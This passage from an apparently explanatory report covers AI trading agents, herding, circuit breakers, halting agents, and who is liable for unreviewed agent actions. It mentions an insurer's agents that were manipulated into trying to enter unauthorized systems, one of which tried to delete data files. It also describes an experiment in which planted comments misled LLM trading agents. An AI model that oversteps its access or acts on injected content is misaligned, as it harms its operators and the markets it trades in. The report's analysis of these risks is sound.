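Economists call this rush to sell the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold. Suppose an investor wants to sell $1 million of shares over an afternoon. Selling at once would cost $5,000 in worse prices, while being caught in a halt would cost an average of $30,000. If *q* is the probability of a halt before the investor finishes, selling at once is better when

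q × $30,000 > $5,000

or when *q* is above about 17%. Each investor who reaches this point pushes the price down, which raises *q* for everyone else.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theory of this kind in 1994. Hui Chen and colleagues later built a model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near its threshold and more likely to reach it. Evidence from real markets is mixed. On the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had daily price limits of 7%, researchers found clear evidence that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into an auction lasting only a few minutes. An industry group that reviewed the four US halts of March 2020 also found no significant effect, but three of them came within about five minutes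 of the opening, which left little time for one to develop.

The effect is hard to measure because prices often approach a threshold while bad news is still arriving, so they might have accelerated anyway. The Spanish result suggests that investors have less reason to hurry if the interruption is short and ends in an auction where they can sell.

### The Bank of England's concern about agents

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that AI agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in stressed markets. She thought the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from those their operators had set. Regulators would then need to know whether they could observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm was using its models properly.

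Breeden listed market-wide guardrails among several remedies that simulations could explore, but did not propose a threshold or say who would operate them. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes the plan sound more advanced than it was. Her list also included building public policy objectives into the agents.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that the risk could grow if autonomous AI starts to outperform older models in tests, because trading firms may then rely on it directly for trading decisions, not just for research and similar tasks. Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that the Bank had already told Parliament its tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs.

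One of these tests is Project Logos, which the Bank is running with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will put asset managers based on language models into a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. In June 2026 the BIS listed the project as ongoing and had not published any results.

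### Experiments on herding

Some earlier experiments were reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat a trading game that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Each player receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier players did, and decides whether to trade. Economists call it an information cascade when a player ignores the clue because of the earlier trades. The models did this in 0–9% of decisions and the professionals in about 20%. When the models did it, they traded against the trend. They followed their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals.

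Earlier trades can contain useful information, and the models were sometimes too reluctant to learn from them. When the researchers gave the models guidance on maximising profit, they joined cascades where that was the better choice, though they still seldom followed the crowd. A bank would probably give its trading agents similar guidance.

In another variation of the game, the researchers made the colour clues red for good news and green for bad, and the models made very few rational decisions. Agents with the same misleading habit could all make the same bad trade without copying each other. Hansen and Lee deliberately set this kind of similarity aside, but it is closer to what Breeden described.

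Simulated markets have also been fairly calm. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), agents generally kept prices near the asset's true value and seldom produced the booms and crashes that human players do. Their final portfolios were also more alike than those of human players. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cautions that this calm may reflect the limited variety of agents in earlier experiments. In its markets, each with six agents and 50 periods, different models behaved very differently.

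Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similar models' trades are. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the true value. The remaining part was correlated between models, and more strongly between more capable ones. A crowd of similar agents, like the panels of model reviewers, therefore amounts to only a few independent ones. The paper reports a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010 however many agents trade, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. Going from ten agents to a million would then reduce the variance of their average trade only from about 0.011 to 0.010.

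Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, so buying from several suppliers may not help much. The link between similarity and capability is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

The effect of this similarity depended on what the agents had read. In a simulated market for one asset, replacing random traders with agents brought the price closer to the true value. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments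 were neutral.

The test was harsh because the comments told the agents to trade on a lower estimate and the agents had no other source to check. The researchers also didn't put people in the same position, so the experiment doesn't show that agents are easier to mislead than people. But it does show how a false report could reach every agent at once while the orders passing through each firm's own controls were all of a normal size.

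### Making agents react at different times

Agents may react alike because of both the model and the rules around it. Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage savings for many clients in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. Some agents automatically sell when prices become more volatile, and some halve a client's risky holdings after a 15% loss. Agents that checked these rules daily and traded at once caused severe market falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by software that reviewed each client once a month.

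Kohli tested several remedies in a market where agents managed 5% of the money, and measured the size of the worst 1% of five-day falls that the agents caused.

| Change | Effect on severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | No measurable change |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Varying the rules that trigger selling | 52% smaller |
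| Capping agents' trading on days when it passes 20% of normal market volume | 35% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Used alone, the cap took effect on 14.6% of days. Combined with the other two changes, it took effect on only 0.7%, so a market whose agents react at different times may rarely need a halt. In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without the changes and by 2.5 points with all three.

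Changing providers made little difference because the agents' opinions mostly moved money between shares, while the selling rules moved it out of the market. A variety of providers did help when one provider's model went wrong. A false signal to a provider serving 80% of agents lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider was one of ten serving equal numbers of agents.

These agents were equations, not language models, and they had no rule for selling early to avoid the cap, so the simulation could not produce a magnet effect. Real agents might well read an exchange's rules and sell before a halt. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that regulators could place "cognitive guardrails" in agents' prompts, but identical instructions in every prompt would give the agents one more thing to react to in the same way.

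Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, are more pessimistic about halts in general. They prove that monitoring and circuit breakers cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster, and conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one model in advance. The proof assumes that no review can intercept the irreversible action, so the result follows fairly directly. The result applies to data that agents have already leaked, but less to a share sale that an exchange can delay or a payment that a bank can hold for two days. Kohli's results suggest that limiting dependence on one model would protect a market from that model's failure but not from selling rules that many firms share.

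### Halting agents outside markets

An exchange can halt trading because it handles every order in its market and can see the price. Agents that send emails, change records or order supplies act on thousands of separate systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of agents at different organisations that reach similar decisions about when to share personal data. If those decisions were wrong, each organisation could stop its own agents but might not know that the others had the same problem.

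The owners of the systems that agents use could stop part of the activity. For example, a payment network could refuse all payments from agents if those payments were labeled. Model providers could stop more. Kohli cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and that three providers received 88% of companies' spending on AI models in an earlier survey. These figures suggest that a few companies could stop much of the agent activity within minutes, although they do not measure that activity directly. The companies could not stop models that customers run on their own computers.

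A provider would also need something to measure in place of a share index. It can count the tool calls its models request, and a sudden rise in deletion commands across many customers could be one trigger for a halt. But it usually can't see whether those deletions were mistakes. Kohli proposes a way for financial platforms to add up their agents' trades so that a supervisor sees the total but no client's data. Other industries could pool counts of their agents' actions in a similar way.

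A complete halt could easily cost more than it saved. Suppose a provider is running a million agent tasks, and a shared fault causes 500 of them to destroy $2,000 of data an hour each, or $1 million in total. If stopping a harmless task costs its user $5 an hour on average, stopping everything costs the other users about $5 million an hour. If the provider can trace the fault to one tool that 20,000 tasks are using, it can stop only those, which costs the users of the harmless ones about $97,500 an hour. Some users would lose much more than the average, such as a broker whose agents are correcting trades just before the evening cut-off.

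In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority, which provides some evidence of what a sudden cut-off does. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. The use of tools for evading internet blocks also rose. Users adapted quickly, which limited the disruption, but the operators of faulty agents could also get round a safety halt by using such tools or switching to another provider.

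People and companies now rely on AI for much more than they did in 2023, so a halt today would probably do more harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that as people's skills decline, giving up a shared model becomes harder than adopting it was. A halt could also spread problems, as the trading pauses of August 2015 did, if working pipelines at other companies were waiting for the halted agents' output.

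A milder option would work like the price band, which blocks trades at extreme prices and lets the rest continue. A provider could temporarily refuse tool calls that delete data or send money, while letting its agents keep reading and drafting. An agent that mostly reads information, like the one that investigates alarms at Amazon, could continue nearly all its work.

It is less clear who would have the authority to order a halt. The UK has a regime for supervising technology suppliers that are critical to its financial system, but in April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that its powers were "sitting unused", according to Bruce. The government expected to choose the first suppliers for the regime that year. A switch that can stop thousands of organisations' agents would also be dangerous if someone used it maliciously or by mistake. Breeden cited the security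 company CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which was meant to protect customers but disrupted them instead.

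## Who answers for an action nobody reviewed

Someone has to bear the losses that occur before a halt takes effect. When a clerk approved each trade, an employer or a regulator could ask that clerk to explain a bad one. Now that no clerk is involved, financial rules hold the firm responsible for what its software does and require people at the firm to vouch for its controls. Regulators are taking the same approach to AI agents, but under the contracts for using agents, the customer often bears the losses.

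### The chief executive's signature

Under Rule 15c3-5, the US rule on pre-trade controls, a broker must review its controls at least once a year and document the review. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

In March 2012, about five months before the router failed, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC found that this wording was an unintentional drafting error, and that the chief executive had not noticed it and believed the certificate confirmed compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, also believing that Knight complied. The SEC treated the wording as a violation in itself, since a firm can have a process for writing controls without having adequate controls.

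The word may have come from another form. FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes* requires the chief executive to sign a separate certificate each year, which covers only whether the firm has processes for maintaining and testing its compliance policies. Brokers had been signing certificates of this kind since a similar rule took effect in December 2004, according to FINRA's *Notice to Members 04-79*. The SEC did not trace the error, so the connection is only a guess.

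Correct wording on the certificate would not have protected Knight, because the chief executive would presumably have signed that too. The real problem was the incomplete review work behind the certificate, which all nine signers relied on. Staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate a control or just confirm that it existed. Knight's written description of its controls initially left out a trading group that produced much of its volume. It did not cover the market-making desk until July 2012, although that desk had already had several erroneous trades. The chief executive knew in March that staff were still revising the description.

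The SEC's settlement with Knight required a stronger certificate. Knight had to hire an independent consultant and could not dismiss them without the SEC staff's approval. The consultant could not work for Knight in any other role for two years afterwards. They had to examine the controls, recommend changes, certify that Knight had made the changes and that the controls were reasonably designed, and review the controls again within 180 days. This would cost far more than an annual signature, which may be why the SEC required it only after a disaster.

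### Self-assessments, algorithm records and named managers

The annual review that RTS 6 requires of European firms passes through risk managers, internal auditors and senior management, so more people in different jobs see the evidence than did at Knight. But the firm is still reviewing itself. The UK's version of these rules already applied to Citigroup's London broker-dealer when its trader entered the $444 billion order.

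EU rules also require a firm reporting a trade to its regulator to identify the person or algorithm that decided to make the trade, and the one responsible for executing it. If both a person and an algorithm were involved in the execution, the firm must decide which was primarily responsible, using criteria set in advance. High-frequency traders must keep records of their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. An operator of agents could adopt the same practice, but to explain a decision later, it would need to record the model version and prompt in use as well as the agent's name.

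The UK goes further by holding individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators have to prove this failure, because Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove they had acted properly. Firms must also certify each year that the staff below senior managers who approve and monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

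Regulators have rarely fined managers for technology failures. The best-known example followed the UK bank TSB's move to a new computer system in April 2018, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. TSB had outsourced the work to a sister company, which relied on dozens of subcontractors. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB managed this supplier properly. Two regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million. Abarca was responsible for finding out whether the supplier was ready, even though he had not written the faulty software or directly caused the outage. That duty would apply in much the same way to a manager who buys agents.

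### How penalties compare with losses

Regulators' penalties for failures of trading systems bear little relation to the size of the losses.

| Failure | Approximate loss | Penalty | Penalty as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, Facebook's market debut, 2012 | $500 million, mostly to brokers | $10 million | 2% |
| Knight, 2012 | $460 million | $12 million | 3% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | $38 million | $7 million | 18% |
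| Citigroup, 2022 | $48 million | £61.6 million (about $78 million) | 160% |

Regulators penalised firms for weak controls rather than for the damage done, so the ratios depend partly on luck. Goldman, for example, avoided a far larger loss because trades were cancelled. Two regulators penalised Citigroup, which had made smaller errors in earlier years. Four cases are too few to show whether penalties are rising, and the UK and US authorities set them differently.

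The penalty was small compared with Knight's loss, which forced the firm to seek a rescue and later merge with a competitor. The risk of such a large loss should have persuaded Knight to pay for a second technician to check the installation. It did not, apparently because nobody at the firm had considered that the router could fail in this way. The threat of a larger fine would probably not have led anyone to consider it.

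Penalties matter more when the losses fall on others, as they did at Nasdaq. Nasdaq's rules limited what it owed its members for system failures to $3 million a month. It got the SEC's permission to pay up to $62 million, still only about an eighth of the estimated losses.

Suppose a control costs a firm $1 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $100 million failure from 3% to 1%. It prevents an average loss of $2 million a year, so a firm that bears the whole loss should buy it. Now suppose the firm's contracts pass 90% of the loss to customers, and that a failure would also bring a $12 million penalty. The control then saves the firm an average of only $440,000 a year:

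2% × ($10 million + $12 million) = $440,000

This firm would save money by doing without the control. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million to change its decision.

### The futures rule that the CFTC dropped

US futures markets nearly had a detailed rule as well. The CFTC proposed Regulation AT in November 2015, when automated orders already made up most futures trading. It would have required pre-trade controls at trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades, and exchanges. Firms would have had to test and monitor their algorithms, and some that traded only their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. The first version also called for annual reports on their controls, certified by a chief executive or chief compliance officer.

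Supporters argued that anyone able to send thousands of orders a second should meet the same basic standards, whether or not they had customers. A firm trading its own money can disrupt a market as badly as a broker can. They also wanted investigators to be able to reconstruct what an algorithm had done.

The fiercest objection was to a provision in the first version that would have let the CFTC and the Department of Justice inspect firms' source code without a subpoena. Trading firms regard this code as their most valuable secret and feared leaks. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner and later the CFTC's chairman, was among the strongest critics. The industry also argued that it already had most of the proposed controls, that three layers of them would duplicate one another, and that detailed technical requirements would soon be out of date. The critics were still not satisfied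 after the CFTC revised the proposal in 2016. The revised version reduced the layers to two, limited the rule to firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average, and would have required the commissioners to approve any request for code made without a subpoena.

In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal, and that December it voted three to two to adopt three principles instead. They require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC. Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that principles could adapt as technology changed. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against them, thought they added little to what exchanges already had to do.

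Knight's case partly supports each side. The SEC could point to specific requirements that Knight had broken, which would be harder under a principle of reasonableness. But a detailed rule with a mandatory certificate had already been in force for a year, and Knight had treated much of it as paperwork. The largest difference may be that the 2020 principles apply to exchanges, so they do not directly require a firm trading its own money to test its algorithms or to name anyone responsible for them.

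### Regulators' positions on agents

Breeden's remark that a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic" was part of an argument about responsibility. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. For payments, she listed three problems that regulators and the industry had yet to solve: how users can securely consent to an agent making several transactions, how to settle disputes and assign liability when one of those transactions is wrong or fraudulent, and how authorities can avoid a fragmented market as AI firms and payment systems develop their own agent protocols. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the authorities had insisted that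 existing frameworks were enough.

The FCA has put more emphasis on continuity. Its chief executive said in June 2026 that accountability must remain clear and boards must understand the risks, but that "legislation will never keep up" (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). On 24 November the FCA reminded firms using agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

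These positions are compatible, but incomplete even when combined. The manager in charge of a payment pipeline knows that they are responsible for it, but not yet what counts as taking reasonable steps when nobody could have reviewed each payment.

International guidance may help fill that gap. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposed 12 practices in June. They covered the responsibilities of a firm's board, testing, outside suppliers and human oversight, which firms should match to the risk and autonomy of each use. The practices are voluntary, and smaller firms or less risky uses may need only some of them. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, broadly agreed with the report's account of the risks but asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive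 rules. Much the same objection to prescriptive rules had helped defeat Regulation AT.

The FSB published its final version on 15 October and made the parts on agents stricter. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The FSB also deleted advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The deletion also makes sense for responsibility, because a firm can discipline an employee who ignores an instruction and a regulator can ban one from the industry, but neither sanction means anything to an agent.

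One of the FSB's case studies shows why it was cautious. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

The Chinese-language news report *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026) gives further details of the final version. Firms should follow a principle of "least agency", giving an agent only the permissions and access its task requires. They should also give each agent a unique identifier, so that records distinguish its actions from those of human users. Without one, the actions of an agent that works through an employee's account are recorded as the employee's.

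The same news report describes a multinational bank whose agents monitor more than 80 million transaction signals a day. At one second per signal, checking them all would take nearly 2,800 people working eight-hour days. Monitoring a signal differs from approving a payment, but the figure supports Breeden's view that people cannot check everything.

In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), its analysis of the June draft, the law firm Skadden expected the non-binding practices to influence supervisors. If they do, a manager who set no approval triggers would find it harder to argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

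FINRA was more specific in its oversight report for 2027. It warned that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors, and it suggested safeguards including narrow access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). It also suggested keeping agents out of systems that trade, make payments or change accounts. A broker that followed this advice could still have an agent investigate a missing zero and draft the correction, but a person or conventional software would have to submit it. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure includes simple writing tools, so it doesn't show how many firms would have to change anything to follow the advice.

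### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, recognise automation bias, override or ignore the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

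Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Except in some policing and border control cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This is a maker-checker rule with the machine as the maker. Two checkers also approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders, so the rule's effectiveness will depend largely on whether the checkers look at different evidence.

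The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Technical standards for meeting the requirements were not ready, and companies had asked for more time.

Even then, Article 14 will not cover most of the agent pipelines that a bank might use in its back office. The high-risk uses in finance are assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life or health insurance. Trading, settlement and supplier payments are not on the list, so the Act will require effective human oversight of an agent that rejects a loan application but not of one that sends a $2 million payment.

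### The broker's duty and the user's risk

A US broker must keep control of its pre-trade limits and cannot hand that duty to a customer. But under Robinhood's terms, according to LexBlog, customers accept "all risk for trades executed by AI agents" and for any use of their data by the companies that supply the agents. Robinhood treats an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own, even if the customer has switched off approvals and never saw the trade.

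The broker's duty and the customer's terms can coexist because the duty is owed to the regulator, while the terms decide who loses money. Suppose a customer's agent misreads a news story and buys $9,000 of the wrong company's shares. The order is within every limit, so the broker has done nothing wrong and the customer bears the loss. If the agent instead sends 5,000 identical orders in a minute and the broker's check for duplicate orders fails, the SEC can penalise the broker whatever the customer agreed to. US securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with its rules. But the penalty goes to the Treasury, and the customer would still have to persuade a court or an arbitrator that the broker owed them compensation.

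One argument for placing this loss on customers is that they choose the agent, write its instructions and decide how much money it can use, while a broker cannot inspect a model that runs on another company's computers. But few retail customers can judge whether an agent is reliable, and the broker earns money from connecting it. Robinhood warns that agents may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time, which weakens the case for relying on customers to supervise them.

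General contract law mostly holds people to what their software does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took a similar view in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

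Rules that depend on a person's intentions are harder to apply. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. According to LexBlog, if an agent develops this tactic by itself, it is unclear whose intent a court should examine. The CFTC's staff reminded firms in 2024 that existing rules apply when they use AI, but did not address this problem.

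A Singapore case offers one possible answer. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the trader who had gained from them sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had no right to reverse them. To decide whether the trader had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed when writing the software. That test works for a program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, but the person who wrote an agent's prompt may have had no idea what the agent would do, so the test could excuse almost everyone.

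### When several suppliers build one pipeline

LexBlog predicts that an agent's developer, its platform provider and the customer will dispute responsibility for years unless Congress passes a clearer law. A company that combines agents from several suppliers has even more parties to argue with.

Suppose a company uses agents from three different AI suppliers. The first reads invoices, the second compares them with purchase orders, and the third sends payments. A fraudster submits a forged invoice for $2 million with new bank details. The first agent extracts the details without detecting the forgery, the second finds a purchase order for that amount, and the third sends the payment. The money is gone before anyone notices the fraud.

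The company bears the loss first. Its bank will usually owe nothing because it followed a properly authorised instruction. The fraudster owes the money but has disappeared, so the company's remaining option is to try to recover the loss from the three suppliers.

To recover anything from the three suppliers, the company has to show which agent failed and that the failure broke a contract. Each supplier can blame another. The first can argue that its agent copied the invoice accurately, the second that nobody asked its agent to check bank details, and the third that its agent paid what the others had approved. Suppliers also tend to promise that a service will be available, not that its output will be correct. Many limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous year. If the company paid the three suppliers $60,000, $40,000 and $100,000, and won against all three, it could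 recover at most $200,000 under such terms, a tenth of its loss.

New EU rules on defective products will not change this much. They cover software, including AI, that suppliers put on the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants will not have to prove that the supplier was careless. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a company that paid a forged invoice cannot use them. The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability law but abandoned it in 2025.

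A financial firm that buys an agent also keeps its regulatory duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and holds firms fully responsible for meeting their obligations when they use outside technology suppliers. The company that assembles the pipeline therefore usually answers to the regulator and bears most of the loss. It is also the only party that can see every handoff. It can negotiate higher liability limits, name one supplier as responsible for the whole pipeline, or make each supplier responsible for specific checks, such as confirming a change of bank details. These terms will be of little use unless the company has kept a record of what each agent received and passed on.
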